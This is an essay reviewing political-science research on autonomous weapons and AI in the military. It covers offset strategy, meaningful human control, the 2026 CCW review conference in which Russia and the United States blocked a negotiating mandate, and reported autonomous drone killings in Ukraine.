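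An offset is a technological answer to an enemy's advantage. Small Wars Journal (2025) gives the usual history. In the 1950s the United States relied on superior nuclear forces to offset the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces in Europe. In the 1970s and 1980s, after the Soviet nuclear arsenal had caught up, the United States turned to stealth aircraft, precision weapons and satellite reconnaissance. The third offset began around 2014. Duck of Minerva's *The Self Fulfilling Prophecy of High Tech War* (2015) reports that Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, declared in November 2015 that great power competition had returned. The following month he said the Pentagon wanted $12 billion to $15 billion in its 2017 budget for autonomy, AI, robotics and big data.

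Watts argues that the offset imaginary shaped what American planners saw as the obvious geopolitical purpose of AI. Planners who believe that technology has twice saved the United States from a stronger enemy would naturally expect AI to do so again, and would see a treaty restricting autonomous weapons as giving up that protection in advance.

American planners may have been responding to China's growing arsenal of missiles, but that threat did not dictate what they chose. Washington could have bought more ships, relied more on allies or sought agreed limits, and the memory of earlier offsets helps to explain why AI seemed the natural choice. It is much harder to show that planners would have chosen differently without that memory, because Work's department also had ordinary military reasons for its budget request, and the same speeches would contain both those reasons and references to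 earlier offsets.

McCarthy's *A "journey to trust" for AI* (2026) is also about the US defence department, but focuses on its internal relations. He argues that adopting AI has changed parts of the relationship between civilians and the military, and ideas of military expertise. In the usual American arrangement, elected civilians decide the aims and defer to officers on how to fight. This gives officers what McCarthy calls epistemic authority, meaning that others accept their judgement as knowledge. Software that recommends targets or plans could move some of that authority to engineers and the companies that employ them.

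This matters for meaningful human control, which assumes that the person in control has useful judgement to contribute. An officer who has learned to trust the machine's recommendation over personal experience still gives the order, so an inspector checking for a human in the required role would find one. McCarthy's title suggests another difficulty. A "journey to trust" is supposed to end in trust, so an officer who doubts the system may seem slow to adapt, even when the doubt is justified.

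### Control by design

Berenike Prem's *Control-by-design?* (2026) looks at control from the engineers' side, examining how developers test and validate autonomous weapons and encode target profiles. A target profile is the pattern of sensor readings that a weapon treats as a match, such as the signal of a certain radar or the shape and heat of a tank. The engineers who write the profile decide what kinds of things the weapon may attack, perhaps years before a war. The commander later chooses where and when to launch it. Biegon and colleagues value the article because it examines design practices in detail, while most research focuses on strategies and speeches.

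Prem's subject changes what the governments in Geneva are arguing about. If control can be built into a weapon, a state can say that the weapon is under human control even when nobody supervises the attack. Russia's list of safeguards relies partly on this idea. The idea has some merit, because a weapon that can only recognise radars will not select people as targets. But engineers cannot foresee every situation. A tank whose crew is trying to surrender still matches the target profile for a tank, and tests are unlikely to include that case.

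### The language of apocalypse

Baldus and Ferl (2026), in *Apocalyptic imaginaries*, compare official documents on autonomous weapons in the CCW with documents on nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They find that officials present both technologies as sources of catastrophe but also as indispensable to national survival. In both debates, they identify an imaginary of exceptionalism, which sets these weapons apart from all others, and an imaginary of control. Together, these imaginaries push governance towards managing risks and stopping the weapons from spreading, and away from disarmament or a preemptive ban.

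One likely reason that talk of catastrophe weakens the case for a ban is that a weapon that could end a civilisation also sounds like one that no government can safely leave to its rivals. If officials also believe that careful management can prevent the disaster, they can keep the weapon and call themselves responsible. Nuclear powers have argued this way for decades. The finding also partly supports Solovyeva and Hynek's complaint that campaigners have made autonomous weapons sound too extreme.

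Cause could also run the other way. Governments that had already decided to keep their weapons would prefer to talk about managing risk, and their official documents would then reflect that decision, not the reason for it. Baldus and Ferl's comparison at least makes coincidence less likely, because the pattern appears in two treaty bodies with different histories, though the two share many of the same powerful members.

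### Europe and the West

The other articles are less directly about autonomous weapons. Mawdsley and Martins find that Europeans disagree about whether to rearm by mass production, as in a war economy, or through disruptive technologies with both civilian and military uses. The two visions can coexist, but they lead to different policies on timing and finance. Lingevičius studies "agentic security", the protection of people's ability to act for themselves, in EU policy on AI. His doctoral thesis, *Fortifying digital Europe*, also examines why the EU treats AI as mainly a technical and commercial matter while stressing its risks. Renic traces how Western states have used ideas of civilisation and barbarism, including racist ones, to justify their military technology.

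### How much imaginaries explain

Biegon and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this research. Scholars adopted the word "imaginary" before agreeing on its meaning, and some use several kinds of imaginary in one article without explaining how they relate. They have also paid little attention to method. Most analyse public documents from Europe and North America, partly because they can rarely observe or question the people who make decisions, though Lingevicius did interview senior officials. Researchers who observe soldiers or diplomats at work get closer to daily practice, but it is unclear whether a wider collective shares the views of the small group they study.

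It is hard to tell from public documents what a government believes, because diplomats and defence officials write them to persuade. An analyst can show that a certain picture recurs in them. It is harder to show whether the writers believed it, or whether money and military advice would have led to the same decisions without it. Nadibaidze faces the same difficulty with Russia's statements.

Researchers in this field usually ask how a policy became possible rather than test what caused it. This approach helps explain why an official in Washington can see a weapon as a necessity when a campaigner sees it as an outrage, and why some options are never considered. It cannot show how much an imaginary mattered compared with budgets, rivals or technical progress, and it gives little basis for predicting when a government will change its mind.

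The special issue's choice of countries also limits what it can show about differences between states. Its articles are mostly about the United States and Europe, and none is devoted to Russia, China or the governments in the Global South that want a treaty. Comparing states with similar armed forces but opposite positions would test the approach better, because military capability could not so easily explain their disagreement.

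Two of the editors, Watts and Ølgaard (2026), also warn in a handbook chapter, *The Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, that popular visions of AI may distort scholars' own research. They want scholars to focus less exclusively on "killer robots" and to look more at how armed forces use AI in current wars, especially the systems that advise commanders on their decisions.

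## Has the journal's work influenced the debate, and have its predictions held?

Several scholars who write for the journal also take part in the debate they study. Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. His 2020 article with Rosert on the campaign's mistakes was therefore partly criticism from within. He has also served on the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of researchers that the German foreign ministry funded to provide analysis for the Geneva talks.

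A second group has formed around the University of Southern Denmark, where Nadibaidze worked on a project led by Ingvild Bode about how autonomous weapons change norms on the use of force. In 2021 Bode and Tom Watts, an editor of the 2026 special issue, published a study of air-defence systems with the campaign group Drone Wars UK. They argued that decades of automation had left the systems' operators with a small role that they could hardly perform well.

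Ideas probably reach Geneva faster through connections like these than through a journal, so it is hard to credit the journal with any influence. A diplomat may hear an argument from Sauer at a workshop without ever reading the article. Rosert and Sauer had also made their case for human dignity a year earlier in a different journal, *Global Policy*.

In March 2026 the University of Copenhagen's page for the article by Maas listed 58 Scopus citations, or about eight a year since 2019, which is respectable for a small field. Its readers include Rosert and Sauer, and McNamara. But Scopus mainly covers academic literature, and government papers in Geneva seldom cite journal articles even when their drafters have read them, so the count shows that scholars use the article but not whether anyone else does.

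### The turn to human control

The journal may have had the most influence on the Stop Killer Robots campaign's move away from a simple ban. Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners in 2020 to demand a positive obligation to keep human control, and much of the debate now uses that language. *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*, on the campaign's website, describes its policy as a call for new law "to ensure human control over force". In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also urged states to preserve meaningful human control. Drafts that the Group of Governmental Experts discussed in 2024 and 2025 referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

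The timing counts against giving the article much credit. Article 36, a British advocacy group, was already promoting "meaningful human control" in 2013, and Rosert and Sauer themselves wrote that the campaign had begun to change its approach in 2019. The campaign's current theme of "digital dehumanisation", about technology that reduces people's value, is close to the dignity argument they recommended, but Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur, had already raised dignity in his 2013 report.

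The article's most distinctive recommendation was to challenge consensus inside the CCW and push for a majority vote. Campaigners and governments have not taken it up. The recommendations that did well were ones others were already making, which suggests that the article described a change already under way and perhaps strengthened it. Better evidence of its influence could still turn up, such as a campaign strategy paper that cites the article or an organiser who remembers being persuaded by it.

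Campaigners have also kept calling for a ban instead of replacing it with a duty of control, as Rosert and Sauer had proposed. The campaign still runs a petition for a treaty "banning killer robots", and the ICRC wants to prohibit unpredictable systems, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. Most supporters of a treaty now want both some prohibitions and a general duty of control.

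Castellanos-Jankiewicz also finds a gap in the Group of Governmental Experts' wording of the duty. The Group's 2026 report covers human control before and during deployment. But once an enemy jams a drone's radio link, the only human decisions left to judge are those made before launch, when nobody had seen the actual target. An operator could follow every procedure and still be unable to say what the drone attacked. Rosert and Sauer's rule would mean little without limits on such missions, which are the ones for which armies most want autonomy.

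### More supporters, but no treaty

In 2020 Rosert and Sauer counted 30 states that supported a ban and thought a norm would begin to spread quickly once about 64 did. Support has grown a great deal since then, though the counts measure different things. On 22 October 2026 a group of 50 states led by Ireland called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The ICRC said more than 70 states supported starting negotiations. By the end of the November conference nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour, according to a Swissinfo report excerpted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

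The coalition has also become more influential now that France, Germany and Italy have joined the Irish call. Under the call, an expert group would negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and report a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting.

Support looks broader still in the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to adopt a resolution. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. Russia voted against both. These resolutions called for a report and consultations, which committed governments to very little, so the votes overstate how many would sign a treaty. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution and against a similar one in 2025.

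If support from a third of all states were enough to tip the balance, results should have begun to show by now. The threshold may be wrong for weapons that armed forces value this highly. The threshold also depended on having influential supporters, and the most important states on autonomous weapons are the United States, Russia, China and Israel. Support from France and Germany helps, but it cannot replace support from the countries with the largest programmes.

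### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's previous review conference, in December 2021, ended without a mandate to negotiate. In 2023 the members asked the Group of Governmental Experts to formulate elements of an instrument by 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Group adopted its final report in September 2026. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the text did not reflect all the experts' progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

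The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Its publisher, Lex International, is an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and parts of the account rest on what delegates said in the corridors. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Early in the week a clear majority still backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish in one year.

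The proposal then became weaker. By Thursday evening its main provisions were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed words, and "consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate". During Friday night the treaty's supporters gave up the word "protocol", first for an instrument that would probably become a protocol and then for an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. Around two in the morning they offered to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases had been removed, and the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

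*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, confirms the main result: two more years of discussion, an accord to "elaborate" by 2028, and no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed a mandate to begin drafting. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. These reactions are compatible because the members will draft something, but any one of them can stop it from becoming law.

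Rosert and Sauer were therefore right that consensus would hold the talks back. Their remedy has not been tested, because supporters of a treaty bargained for Russia's consent instead of calling for a vote, and the new mandate includes the words "by consensus". Their advice to stay in the CCW has held up less well. The campaign now has more states behind it than Norway had when it took cluster munitions out of the CCW, so on their own reasoning the case for leaving is much stronger than it was in 2020. Løvold draws that conclusion. The General Assembly is a possible route, since it set up the negotiations that produced the nuclear ban treaty in 2017.

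A separate treaty would still start without the main military powers, and perhaps without some of their allies. Britain did not join the Irish call. Some governments that supported negotiations in Geneva may have done so partly because they expected Russia to block them.

### Russia, and now the United States

Nadibaidze expected Russia to be very hard to persuade on any grounds, and nothing at the conference suggests otherwise. On the last scheduled day, Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) still named Russia as the obstacle. According to Løvold, the head of the Russian delegation insisted that Moscow had not authorised the delegation to agree to negotiations of any kind. If that is true, neither appeals to dignity nor Nadibaidze's preferred arguments about escalation and nuclear stability would have persuaded the delegation that week.

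The forecast was correct, but it is weak evidence for her explanation, since anyone who looked only at Russia's military interests would have predicted the same thing. The American position also complicates her explanation. Bot Mutiny reports that Washington largely favours letting each state impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law. This is close to what Russia has wanted for years. The two governments have very different histories and ideas of their place in the world, yet both resisted the same sentence. The American vote also changed within two years, which a new administration explains better than a deep-rooted national identity, since such an identity could not change nearly that fast.

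Expert communities have also fallen somewhat short of Maas's hopes. Scholars, engineers and lawyers have supplied the Geneva talks with analysis for over a decade and helped give the delegates a shared vocabulary. But nothing comparable to the Pugwash Conferences seems to connect Russian and Western specialists on autonomous weapons, and they have found it much harder to meet since 2022.

### Autonomous killings in Ukraine

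In 2020 Rosert and Sauer could say that autonomous weapons had no known victims and sounded like science fiction. Two reports from the war in Ukraine have changed that, though one is better supported than the other.

The earlier incident took place near Bakhmut in about 2024 and became public in June 2026 through Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. In his account, as retold by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), the company's quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which software was supposed to find and attack any target in a set area. Human-piloted drones later inspected the area and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the company inferred that the autonomous drones had killed them. Nobody appears to have seen this happen, and the claim rests on a single test and comes from a manufacturer with a product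 to sell. A Ukrainian commander said his own pilots used only semi-autonomous systems, with people making the key decisions.

The evidence for the other incident is stronger. In July 2026 a Russian drone that looked like a small model aeroplane killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people taking shelter. Forensic analysis found no link to a human operator. The drone steered itself with an Nvidia minicomputer. Ruberry (2026) writes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that the computer is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets.

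The two incidents do not show that autonomous weapons are in general use. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had appeared in select instances in conflict zones, and the agency reported that no widespread rollout had followed. Still, opponents of a treaty can no longer dismiss these weapons as a distant prospect. It is now very hard for any state, and especially Russia, to repeat Russia's old argument that rules are premature because no fully autonomous weapon exists.

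Rosert and Sauer's point that autonomous weapons cause no characteristic injury still holds. The people in Zaporizhzhia died in an explosion much like those that other drones cause every week. Investigators needed the wreckage to establish that no pilot was involved, which a photograph of the scene could not show. Campaigners can now point to victims, but they still have to explain how these deaths were different.

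The July case also fits the dignity argument poorly. The weapon was searching for fuel tanks and hit something on the way, so no machine decided that those three people should die. The older objection, that such weapons cannot be trusted around civilians, fits much better. Rosert and Sauer expected that objection to weaken as the technology improved, and in the long run it may, but in 2026 it was still the more obvious objection to a real attack. The Bakhmut test is closer to what they had in mind, because the software could attack anyone it found, but its victims were enemy soldiers, for whom the public has less sympathy.

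Maas's warning about accidents looks more plausible after Zaporizhzhia. The operators had chosen a target in advance, but this degree of human control did not prevent the deaths. It is less clear whether this was a "normal accident" in Perrow's sense. A cheap experimental drone that flies into a building may just be a bad drone, and better engineering could fix that. Testing Perrow's theory would require a more mature system.

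The same drone partly supports Haas and Fischer's prediction that autonomy would free aircraft from radio links that an enemy can jam. Ukraine and Russia have both moved toward such aircraft, but the known autonomous attacks targeted a fuel station and a field position rather than anyone important. Meanwhile, killing enemy leaders in wars between states has become more common without autonomy. Israel killed the chief of staff of Iran's armed forces and the commander of its Revolutionary Guards in the first hours of its attack in June 2025. Piloted jets carried out much of that attack, against people Israeli intelligence had selected beforehand.
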